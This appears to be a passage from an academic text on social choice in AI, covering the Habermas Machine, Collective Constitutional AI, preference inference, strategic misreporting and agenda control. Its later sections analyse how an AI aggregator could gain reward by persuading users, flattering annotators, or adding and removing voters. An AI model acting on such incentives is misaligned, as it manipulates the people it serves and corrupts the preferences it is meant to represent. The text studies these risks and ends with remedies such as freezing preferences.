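Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine uses voting to choose a text. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system with British participants, usually in groups of five.

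In Tessler and colleagues' system, each participant writes a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and Schulze's method selects one based on the predicted rankings. Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule that resists clones, meaning that similar drafts don't split the vote. The system produces several statements this way. The participants then rank these statements themselves, and Schulze's method picks a winner from their rankings. Participants write criticisms of the winning statement, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised version.

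To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. Mediators received training and a bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but no better at including the minority's.

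The comparison with human mediators is good evidence that the machine can write statements people accept, but it shows little about the voting rule. The human mediators were not professionals and wrote one statement per question, while the machine could select from many drafts. The machine also had an advantage because the human mediators' groups had no round of criticism. In three other sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time.

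Tessler and colleagues also used a language model to measure where each text lies between agreement and disagreement with a proposition. In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of participants on average. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. They conclude that the machine avoids a "tyranny of the majority". The minority's extra weight must come from the drafts available to vote on, which the language model rewrites in response to criticism. It can't come from the voting rule, because if three out of five participants rank the same draft first, Schulze's method elects it even if the other two rank it last.

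The main experiments recruited people online. A later one brought together 200 people representative of the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status, and they endorsed the statements about as strongly as the earlier participants had. The machine does not check facts, so a group with mistaken opinions may get a mistaken statement.

### A constitution written from agree and disagree votes

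The developers of constitutional AI normally write the list of principles themselves. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked the public instead. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative in age, gender, income and location except that everyone had to be familiar with generative AI. Participants used a modified version of Polis, an online platform for collecting opinions, to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own statements after 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderation.

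Polis sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. Huang and colleagues then scored each statement by its group-aware consensus:

score = (share of group 1 who agree) × (share of group 2 who agree).

Multiplying the groups' approval rates resembles Nash bargaining, which multiplies people's gains. The researchers accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, so a statement needed the agreement of at least 72.3% of each group, and more from one group if the other was not unanimous.

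The result can differ from a count of total approval. The larger group contained about 65% of the people. Suppose 98% of this group and 70% of the other agree with one statement, while 86% of each group agrees with a second. The first statement has more overall support, 88% to 86%, but it scores 0.69 and the second scores 0.74, so only the second enters the constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants choose would govern. This overlooks the protection that multiplying the two groups' agreement rates gives the smaller group. But the objection holds for minorities that the grouping does not identify. If 10% of people strongly oppose a statement and are spread evenly across the two groups, the statement can still score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and pass easily.

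Each statement gets its own score, so majority cycles can't arise. Independence may fail, however, because Polis groups people by their votes on all the statements. A new statement could therefore move people between groups and change other statements' scores.

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

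| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0 | 22 |

An Elo score summarises how often human raters preferred a model's answers. The difference in harmlessness was barely significant, equivalent to Anthropic's version winning about 53% of comparisons. The public's version showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. It also answered some factual questions that the other version refused. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real.

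About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, so large differences would have been surprising. Only one model was trained on each constitution, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in bias came from chance in training. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that their tests didn't directly measure whether a model follows its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how closely models trained on a constitution follow any specific principle.

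### What the choice of rule changed

Noothigattu and colleagues compared two ways of aggregating the same voters' judgments, although they presented this as a check on accuracy. For 3,000 test dilemmas, they sampled rankings from individual people's models and applied the Borda count, which is a majority vote when there are two outcomes. The winner matched the choice of the averaged model, which adds up utilities, 98.2% of the time with two outcomes and 95.1% with ten. Sampling error may account for some of the mismatches when the outcomes were nearly tied. The check did not include a Condorcet method, which could disagree with Borda when there are more than two outcomes.

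The food-donation test compared the system with human dispatchers, so the improvement could have come from the participants' priorities, the factors in their models or the Borda count. Ranking the past recipients again with the same 23 models under Copeland's or Schulze's rule would show how often a majority preferred a recipient that Borda passed over.

Tessler and colleagues tested how much the Habermas Machine depends on predicting individual preferences and on fine-tuning, but those tests did not show how much it depends on Schulze's method. Using ranked pairs instead could change the result only for groups whose drafts had no Condorcet winner. Comparing Schulze's method with the Borda count, or with a rule that favours the least satisfied participant, would probably reveal more.

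Huang and colleagues mention two alternatives to their selection method, using a different cut-off and giving higher-scoring statements more weight in training, but they did not train a model with either. The choice of rule probably made little difference to most statements, because participants largely agreed. The typical statement was about as divisive as one on which people split 87.5% to 12.5%. Another rule could still have selected different principles near the cut-off. Huang and colleagues published the anonymised votes, so anyone can recount them under another rule, but testing whether the chatbot would behave differently would require training another model.

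## Preferences that are inferred, and the incentive to misreport them

When we recount votes under another rule, we take the votes as given. Developers of AI systems can seldom do that, because they usually infer what people want from a few comparisons, from behaviour or from a model of each person. The inferred votes may be incomplete or wrong, and people who know how the inference works may also try to distort the results.

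### What one comparison per person leaves out

Suppose a large number of people compare answers x and y. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the more someone prefers x, the more often they pick it. The table describes four possible populations, with the average advantage of x over y measured in Bradley–Terry scores:

| Population | One pick each: x chosen | Two picks each: same answer twice | Three picks each: always x / always y | Average advantage of x |
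|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 50% | 12.5% / 12.5% | 0 |
| Half pick x 98% of the time, half 2% | 50% | 96% | 47% / 47% | 0 |
| 20% pick x 98% of the time, 80% pick it 38% | 50% | 62% | 23% / 19% | 0.39 |
| 20% pick x 2% of the time, 80% pick it 62% | 50% | 62% | 19% / 23% | −0.39 |

If each person picks only once, all four populations produce an even split. The developers can't tell whether everyone is indifferent or two halves strongly disagree, or which answer has the higher average utility. Halpern and colleagues explain that this problem arises unless the chance of picking an answer rises linearly with the difference in utility.

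Whether people are indifferent or divided matters for any objective that depends on how benefits are spread. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everybody a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but Nash's product of utilities is higher for the first answer. Asking each person to make a single choice would not reveal the difference.

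Asking everyone twice distinguishes the indifferent population from the divided one, but it doesn't distinguish the last two populations from each other, because two picks between the same answers reveal only the average and the spread of people's pick probabilities. Asking a third time distinguishes them, because people who pick x all three times are more common than people who pick y all three times in one population and less common in the other.

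Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many repeats a developer needs to rank AI models by average utility. An obvious method is to find each person's most likely utility difference within the allowed range and average the results. The limits of the range bias these estimates, and halving the gap between two models can quadruple the number of repeats this method needs. Aiyer and Shao give better methods, for which halving the gap only adds a fixed number of repeats, and prove that no method can improve on this rate. One of them estimates a person's utility difference from w picks of x in d comparisons as

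(H(w) − H(d − w)) ÷ β,

where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, H(0) = 0 and β measures how consistently people choose.

For the third population in the table, with β = 1, the average estimate would be 0.014 after three picks and 0.15 after ten, although the true value is 0.39. The estimate has the right sign early on but takes much longer to approach the right size, because people who nearly always choose x give little evidence of how strongly they prefer it.

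The guarantee also requires that β be known and the same for everyone, and that each repeat be an independent draw. People asked the same question three times will remember what they said, so their answers won't be independent. Even without repeats, data from one person are scarce. Aiyer and Shao cite a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

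### Richer questions

Comparisons of different answers can replace repeats if the answers share features. The earlier result that two comparisons per person can identify the types of voter in a population relies on this, and assumes, among other things, that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. Two comparisons from each person might show, for example, that people who prefer brevity also tend to prefer bluntness, which single comparisons from separate people couldn't show. But the method can't recover preferences about anything the features omit.

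Asking people to choose the best of three answers can reveal clones. Suppose people's utilities for the three answers vary independently, with the same average and spread. People then split evenly between any two answers, and each answer is the favourite of a third of them. If two of the answers are instead near-copies, which people like or dislike together, people still split evenly between any two, but the third answer is now the favourite of half of them. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise choices can't reveal such correlations when utilities follow a normal distribution, and argues for three-way choices. Three-way choices still don't determine the scale of the utilities, since multiplying all of them by the same positive number changes nobody's choice.

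Halpern and colleagues also mention response times. A quick choice may indicate a strong preference, but it may equally mean that the answers were short or the annotator was bored.

All these methods assume that there is a preference to recover, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many annotations express no real preference. In its experiments on two datasets, removing the annotators with the most inconsistent answers changed the majority's judgment about harm on 18.6% of prompts. This large effect has more than one explanation. Some of these annotators may have had weak preferences instead of none, and removing them also changed who was voting.

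Behaviour can reveal even less about people's preferences than comparisons do. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot that watches several people and then acts for all of them. If each person always takes their favourite action, the robot never learns whether there is a second choice that would suit everybody. If it served only one person, knowing their favourite would be enough. One remedy the paper proposes is for the robot to carry out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before, which makes people move on to their next preference.

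### Predicting votes that nobody cast

When someone has answered only a few questions, a model has to predict the rest of their votes, as in the food-donation system and the Habermas Machine. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that treat each user's reward as a mixture of a few components shared by all users, and estimate the mixture from a handful of comparisons. This should work well for people who resemble many others in the data, but when none of the components represents someone's views, the prediction is a blend of other people's views.

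A model's overall accuracy can hide poor predictions for a minority. If it correctly predicts 95% of the votes of nine tenths of the population but only 45% of the votes of the remaining tenth, its overall accuracy is still 90%. Errors that favor one side can also change the result. Suppose 52 out of 100 people prefer A to B, and the model mistakes 10% of A's supporters for supporters of B but only 5% of B's for supporters of A. It then predicts a win for B, by 50.8 votes to 49.2 on average, even though it predicts about 92% of individual votes correctly. The Habermas Machine has some protection against such errors because participants rank the selected statements themselves.

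### Ballots meant to mislead

Even a perfect record of people's answers is misleading if the answers are false. In the five-person example, where three people rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A, the Borda count elects B. If A's three supporters pretend to rank C second, A gets 6 points, C 5 and B 4, so A wins. The other two can retaliate by pretending to rank C first. C then gets 7 points, A 6 and B 2, so C wins, although all five prefer B to C.

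In RLHF, A's supporters would only have to pick C over B when asked to compare the two. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) mention that this incentive follows from the Borda count implicit in standard reward learning.

Condorcet methods elect A in this example, and B's two supporters can't change that. But misreporting can work under these methods too. In the twelve-person cycle, ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny all elect c, the last choice of the four people who rank a over b over c. If those four pretend to prefer b to a, b beats both a and c by 7 to 5 and wins.

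Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if at least three options can win under a voting rule, either one fixed person's favourite always wins or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Their theorem covers rules that use no chance, choose a single winner and accept every possible combination of strict rankings. It doesn't determine how often opportunities to gain by misreporting occur or how much a voter must know to exploit them.

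In 1977 Gibbard extended the result to rules that use chance. A strategyproof rule based on rankings must be a lottery over rules in which either only one person's ballot matters or only two options can win. If the rule must also elect any option that everyone ranks first, the only possibility left is the method mentioned earlier of choosing a voter at random, with odds fixed in advance.

Restricting the preferences people may have can remove the incentive to misreport them, just as it can avoid the impossibility in Arrow's theorem. Suppose three people have single-peaked preferences about the temperature of a room, with ideals of 18, 20 and 21 degrees, and the thermostat is set to the median of their requests, which is 20. If the person who wants 21 asks for 30, the median is still 20. Wojtowicz and colleagues apply a general principle about strategyproof rules to AI systems. Under such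 a rule, the other people's reports determine each person's menu of possible outcomes, and each person gets their favourite from their menu. Here, the requests for 18 and 20 give the third person a menu from 18 to 20, which they can't extend by lying.

### Behaviour meant to mislead

Gibbard's theorems apply when people choose what the rule receives as input. They therefore also apply to an agent that learns preferences by observation, if people know that it is learning from what they do. People can then change their behaviour to influence what the agent learns, just as voters can falsify their ballots.

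Fickinger and colleagues study misreporting in assistance games, in which a robot tries to help a person whose goals it must learn from demonstrations. A single person benefits when the robot learns their true goals, but when there are several people, each may gain by misleading it. Fickinger and colleagues show that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies, with demonstrations in place of ballots, when the demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does later.

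They also constructed such a deception against maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard way of inferring goals from behaviour. A robot using this method with several people tries to match the average of what they demonstrated. Suppose a heating system learns this way from two people. One wants 18 degrees and sets the dial to 18. The other wants 21, but setting the dial to 21 would produce only 19.5, so they set it to 24, which produces 21. The first person could then set the dial to 12 to bring the temperature back to 18, and so on until the two reach opposite ends of the dial.

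In a simulated grid of 30 squares, one person's best response was to demonstrate honestly when the other person's goals were fairly similar, but to take a misleading route when they were quite different. In a follow-up, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that a computer can find the most useful deception quickly, so the difficulty of calculating it offers little protection. Their real example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which pranksters taught to make racist comments in less than 24 hours in 2016. The pranksters knew that Tay was learning from them, unlike people whose ordinary conversations a developer collects afterwards.

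The proposed remedy is to learn from behaviour that has real consequences for the person. Suppose three people vote among three options by plurality, and ties are broken by lot. One voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two vote for this voter's second and third choices. An honest vote makes a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average. A vote for the second choice makes it win, which is worth 0.4, so the voter gains by lying. Now suppose the voter also receives the option they vote for, once, before the group's decision takes effect. Honesty is then worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and lying 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The share of all possible sets of values for which a voter could ever gain by lying falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

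This remedy works less well the more the agent matters. The first of the two papers acknowledges that the demonstration counts for less the more often the robot acts afterwards. A person who trains a system for a week and then lives with its decisions for ten years has a good reason to put up with a week of uncomfortable, misleading demonstrations. Reading preferences directly from people's brains would prevent such demonstrations, but someone could still gain by changing their own preferences, as in the earlier thought experiment about brain modification.

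### The price of strategyproof training

Kleine Buening and colleagues look for a training method that gives annotators no reason to lie. They assume that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that annotators care about how the final system behaves. For one existing method, they construct a case in which a single annotator makes the result almost as bad as possible by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

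They then prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable welfare, where k is the number of annotators. Suppose each of 100 people has a favourite answer worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, while a compromise is worth 0.99 to everybody. The compromise has a total value of 99, but following one person's ballot, whether that person is fixed in advance or drawn at random, produces a total of 1.

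To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption and accept a small incentive to lie. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's feature weights from that person's comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians that the margins allow.

The added assumption is that the system can vary the average level of each feature independently of the others. If the estimates are exact, the best policy makes each feature as high or as low as possible, depending on the sign of its median weight. This amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature, so exaggeration doesn't help. If the estimates are inexact, the guaranteed limit on what an annotator can gain by lying falls to a tenth of its size when everyone provides a hundred times as many comparisons.

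A language model is unlikely to meet the assumption, because features such as length and completeness tend to vary together. The welfare guarantee also relies on the median approaching the average as the number of annotators grows, which fails when a small group cares much more than everyone else. If 95 people give a feature a weight of 0.01 and five give it −1, the median is 0.01 but the average is about −0.04, so the method promotes a feature that reduces total welfare. Keeping the guarantee equally strong with twice as many annotators may also require four times as many comparisons from each.

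Wojtowicz and colleagues split the decision in a similar way, with a separate vote on each choice between two actions, and proved this method strategyproof. Gibbard's 1977 result doesn't rule it out, because assuming that utilities are weighted sums of features excludes many possible preferences. In one version, a randomly drawn person decides each choice. They proved that this version's welfare loss can be arbitrarily large when a few people care intensely and the majority mildly wants the opposite. The loss was limited on data about kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving cars and chatbot answers. But the researchers inferred strength of preference from the consistency of people's choices, so these results depend on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

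They also prove that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof if annotators' answers contain no noise and the questions in training match those in use. Like their earlier result about a lottery over annotators, this one concerns a system that chooses between pairs of actions with the probabilities its scores imply, so it doesn't contradict the Borda example. A supporter of A who falsely picks C over B moves the system towards C in that choice, which is bad for them, and gains nothing overall from the other choices. The lie helps them only when developers train the system to give the highest-scoring answer.

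The condition about noise also matters. Someone with a slight preference for x might honestly pick it 60% of the time, but by picking it every time, they would move the vote five times as far from an even split. The same tactic would work against methods that use repeated picks to measure strength of preference, and a person who knew that response times counted could click faster. Collecting richer information therefore gives people a new reason to misreport their preferences, and it helps developers find the option with the highest average utility only as long as people answer honestly.

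Some researchers settle for limiting the gain from lying. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method that bounds how much more often a group can get its favourite answer by lying. Developers could also search for lies that would help the liar before deploying a system. An and Du report that designers of machine-learned auctions already do this, but that a weak search can miss the most effective lies and make an auction look safer than it is.

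How much this matters in practice depends on who is answering. A paid annotator who supplies a few hundred of a million comparisons has little influence and may not care about the result. An organised group in a public consultation has more influence and cares more about the result. In the vote on a chatbot's constitution described earlier, a statement needed the agreement of at least 72.3% of each group. If 28% of the smaller group, or roughly 100 participants, had opposed a statement, it would have failed even if everyone else agreed. Such a bloc was hard to assemble because the participants were recruited as a representative sample, a protection that an open website would not have had.

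## An aggregator that writes the options and changes the voters

An AI system that combines people's preferences often writes the options and may also change what people want before they choose. This can give it much more influence than any voter, since a voter who misreports their preferences changes only their own ballot. Voting theory usually treats the options and the voters' preferences as fixed.

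### Choosing the order of the votes

Committees often vote on options two at a time. The first two options face each other in a majority vote, the winner faces the third, and so on until one is left. Political scientists call this the amendment procedure. Take the twelve people whose majorities form a cycle, and suppose they vote honestly:

| First vote | Second vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| a beats b, 9 to 3 | c beats a, 8 to 4 | c |
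| b beats c, 7 to 5 | a beats b, 9 to 3 | a |
| c beats a, 8 to 4 | b beats c, 7 to 5 | b |

If people vote sincerely, the option introduced last wins, so the agenda setter, who chooses the order, can make any of the three win. Strategic voting doesn't remove this power. If the first vote is between a and b, voters can foresee that a would then lose to c, while b would beat c. The first vote is therefore a choice between c and b, so the seven who prefer b to c vote for b, and b wins. A setter who wants c can still get it by putting a last.

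*Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015) gives a fast algorithm for finding an order that produces the setter's preferred outcome, provided that voters are honest and such an order exists. None exists if the options include a Condorcet winner and the setter wants a different option, because a Condorcet winner survives every vote it enters.

### McKelvey's theorem

In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that a setter who can choose the options as well as their order will almost never face this obstacle. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) explains the theorem using a model in which each option is a point in a space of two or more dimensions, and people prefer options closer to their own ideal point. A chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other unless there is a point that no other point beats, which is almost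 never the case. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends the result by showing that such a chain can also connect almost any two points when people have continuous utilities and no two people's preferences coincide locally.

For example, suppose three people vote on an assistant's style, described by two numbers. Their ideal styles are (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the assistant starts at (3, 3). The table gives each person's distance from their ideal after each vote:

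| Style | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Who prefers it to the previous style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | |
| (6, 6) | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 2 and 3 |
| (6, −5) | 7.8 | 6.4 | 16.2 | 1 and 2 |
| (14, 3) | 14.3 | 5.0 | 15.7 | 2 and 3 |
| (−13, 3) | 13.3 | 23.2 | 14.8 | 1 and 3 |

Every change wins by 2 to 1, but after four votes all three people are worse off than at the start.

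This degree of control requires a setter who knows everyone's preferences, voters who honestly support even tiny improvements, and no limit on the number of options or how far apart they are. Feld and colleagues show that moving away from the centre of opinion usually takes either an impractically long series of votes or very large jumps between options, like the last step in the table. They conclude that plausible agendas will probably end near the centre.

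A developer who replaces a chatbot whenever users prefer a new version to the current one is running this kind of agenda. If each version differs only slightly from the last and the developer has no other aim, the chatbot will probably stay close to the centre of opinion. But if users would prefer any of several new versions to the current one and the developer always releases the most profitable of them, the developer is acting as an agenda setter, perhaps without realising it.

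Strategic voters are a weaker safeguard than political scientists once thought. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, study a setter who adapts each proposal to the results so far. In their main example, the setter ranks four policies w, x, y, z, from best to worst, and one possible set of three voters ranks them as follows:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
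| 1 | z, w, x, y |
| 2 | x, y, z, w |
| 3 | y, z, w, x |

The initial policy is z and there are three rounds. In each round, the setter proposes her favourite among the policies that a majority prefers to the current one. She begins with y. If the voters accept it, she will propose x and then w, and the final policy will be w. If they reject it, she will propose y again and then x, and the final policy will be x. Two of the three voters prefer w to x, so y passes and the setter eventually gets w, her favourite, although all three voters prefer z to w. If she had to announce her proposals in advance, the best she could get from strategic voters would be x.

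Ali and colleagues prove that a setter with enough rounds always gets her favourite policy if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer to it. This condition almost always holds when policies differ in three or more dimensions. It also holds when the setter can combine policies with payments between people, unless the voting rule gives somebody a veto. The result depends on a deadline, since other researchers have found that a setter has much less power when negotiations can continue indefinitely.

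### When the system writes the options

The Habermas Machine, which drafts group statements and ranks them by Schulze's method, avoids the problem of order by comparing all the drafts together. But no voting rule can elect an option that isn't on the list. In the five-person example, A is the Condorcet winer, beating B and C by 3 to 2 each. If the system never drafts A, B beats C by 5 to 0, which looks like a stronger mandate than A's even though three of the five people prefer A to B.

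A system can have this effect without having any aim. If a language model tends to write moderate, polished statements, participants won't get to vote for a blunt one. *Habermolt* (2026) compares ten ways for AI agents to deliberate on people's behalf, according to who writes the candidate statements and who chooses among them. In one group of methods, a language model reads all the opinions and writes a single statement, so there is no vote. In another, it writes 15 statements for the agents to rank. Two methods in this second group differ only in the prompt for writing candidates. One prompt favours distinct policies and the other favours distinctive minority positions, so whoever writes the prompt helps decide which statements can win.

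Choosing which questions to ask has a similar effect. Suppose a system asks the twelve people about only two of the three pairs and assumes that the group's ranking is consistent. If it skips a and c, it learns that a beats b and b beats c, and concludes that a is best. If it skips a and b, it concludes that b is best, and if it skips b and c, that c is best. A developer might skip one pair just to save money.

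Some rules limit this power. Letting participants add options, as the Polis platform did in the vote on a chatbot's constitution, stops the system from controlling the whole list. Requiring the final vote to be against the status quo, as Feld and colleagues say English-speaking parliaments normally do, guarantees that a majority prefers any change to the starting point. This rule would have blocked the move to (−13, 3), because all three people prefer (3, 3). A developer could apply it by testing each new version against the original as well as the current one, but the setter could still choose any version that beats the original.

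*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) recommends treating AI-generated collective judgments as compasses that help a group form its preferences, rather than as fixed points that settle a decision. This gives people a chance to notice a missing option, but it doesn't protect them if they rely too heavily on the system, a risk the paper warns about.

### Changing the voters

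Choosing the options leaves people's preferences as they are. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a paper from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, examines how someone could change the preferences that a system aggregates. His main routes are these:

- **Who is counted.** Designers can include only people who are likely to agree with them. If they excluded three of the five people who rank c first in the twelve-person example, ranked pairs would elect a instead of c.
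- **How the system measures views.** Designers can use loaded questions or restrict the available answers. Outsiders can hack the system or feed it misleading data.
- **What people believe.** The methods range from teaching and open debate to disinformation and forced assimilation.
- **Who exists.** Governments have used killing, forced sterilisation and fertility policy to change the make-up of populations.

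In Baum's starkest example, one country builds a powerful AI that follows the combined values of everyone alive, while another invests in weapons. The second country can take control of the AI's values by killing everyone in the first. A rule that counts only living people does not treat this as illegitimate, because it no longer counts the victims' values. Baum concludes that designers need an ethical standard from outside the aggregate to tell good influence from bad, because the influence changes the aggregate itself.

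His examples come from politics and thought experiments, and he notes that the few existing systems of this kind are mainly for research. The manipulators he describes are mostly people and states, but the AI system itself might use some of the same methods if its reward depended on how satisfied people were.

### Why easier preferences pay

Suppose that people have preferences θ₁ in the first period and θ₂ in the second, and that the system takes actions x₁ and x₂. Write R(x, θ) for people's total satisfaction with action x when they have preferences θ. A system whose reward is people's satisfaction at the time maximises

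R(x₁, θ₁) + R(x₂, θ₂).

If x₁ can change θ₂, the system may gain by giving up some satisfaction now to make people easier to satisfy later.

Consider an assistant that gives ten people the same kind of answer. Eight want thorough answers, which it writes only moderately well, and two want quick ones, at which it excels:

| Satisfaction | Thorough answers | Quick answers |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight | 6 | 2 |
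| Each of the two | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | 52 | 36 |

The assistant could give thorough answers in both periods. Or it could spend the first period persuading everyone that quick answers are better, which would reduce total satisfaction in that period to 30. In the second period, each of the ten would then get 10 from quick answers.

| Plan | Period 1 | Period 2 | Total | Total by the original preferences |
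|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give thorough answers twice | 52 | 52 | 104 | 104 |
| Persuade, then give quick answers | 30 | 100 | 130 | 66 |

Persuasion increases the assistant's reward by 26, although it scores much lower by people's original preferences. Over T periods the gain is 48T − 70, so the incentive to persuade grows the longer people use the system.

Replacing the sum with a count of people who get the kind of answer they want weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. The assistant would get 8 points per period for giving thorough answers. If it persuaded everyone first, it would get nothing in the first period and 10 points in each later one, so its total would be higher from the sixth period on. The gain comes entirely from ending the disagreement, because if all ten people had wanted thorough answers from the start, changing their minds could not have increased the count.

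*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result for settings with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the best achievable average reward is higher after the change, influencing people is optimal for a system that plans over a long enough period. Planning over a shorter period can remove this incentive but may create others, such as an incentive to show clickbait, which can raise engagement today but make users trust the system less tomorrow.

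Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning optimise a score of this kind, because they count each click according to what the user wants at the time. In RLHF, annotators usually judge an answer after reading it, so a model can score higher by flattering them or sounding authoritative. Whether a particular system learns to influence people depends on what the training rewards, what the system can do, and what it tries during training.

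### How well AI systems persuade

AI systems are now effective at changing people's views, at least for a short time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked by text with an AI or human persuader, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the changes with those in a control group that discussed a non-political subject with an AI.

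| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. If 60 people in 100 opposed a proposal and 48% of them switched while no one else changed sides, the proposal would go from losing 60–40 to winning about 69–31.

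The AI's lead seems to come from how much information it provides. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had practised against it. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell when a persuader was inaccurate. A developer could therefore reduce an aggregator's influence by making it write less, but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

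The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children from a £1 bonus. People gave about 21 pence more than the control group after talking to an AI and about 7 pence more after talking to a professional canvasser.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded by a follow-up 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The donation effects had also become undetectable. A system that records people's views immediately after talking to them would therefore influence the result far more than one that waits months. Repeated conversations might make the effect last, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test this.

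These systems had instructions to persuade, and the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers. The experiments are strong evidence that an aggregator could shift the views it measures, but they did not test whether a system would do so without being told to.

### Copied and newly created voters

Changing people's minds takes at least a conversation, but Baum points out that creating artificial minds could be as simple as copying software onto new hardware. If these minds could vote, whoever made the most copies could control the result. In the twelve-person example, b loses to a by 9 to 3. Adding seven copies of someone who ranks b over c over a would make b the Condorcet winner, beating a by 10 to 9 and c by 14 to 5.

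Clone-resistant voting rules don't help here, because they protect against near-identical options rather than near-identical voters. Treating all voters alike, usually a basic requirement of fairness, gives each copy a full vote. Adding up utilities has the same weakness, since each copy adds its utility to the total.

Making copies share one vote would solve the problem for exact copies. But copies may develop different views as they live separate lives, and each may then have a reasonable claim to its own vote. Someone could also create minds that differ just enough to count as separate. Designers would need to decide how different two minds must be to get separate votes, much as they do when giving less weight to near-identical answers. Baum suggests that artificial minds might not deserve a vote if they are too easy to manipulate, since one attack could change the views of every copy.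 But if they have morally important interests, excluding them would leave those interests without a vote.

An aggregator could also create or remove voters to improve its own score. With thorough answers, average satisfaction among the ten people is 5.2. Adding 90 minds whose satisfaction is 10 with any answer raises the average to 9.52 without helping any of the original ten. Removing the two people who want quick answers, without adding anyone, raises the average from 5.2 to 6.

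### Freezing, extrapolating and penalising

The simplest remedy is to score outcomes by the preferences people held at a fixed date before the system acts. In the two-period example, thorough answers then score 104 and persuasion scores 66, so the assistant no longer gains by changing people's minds.

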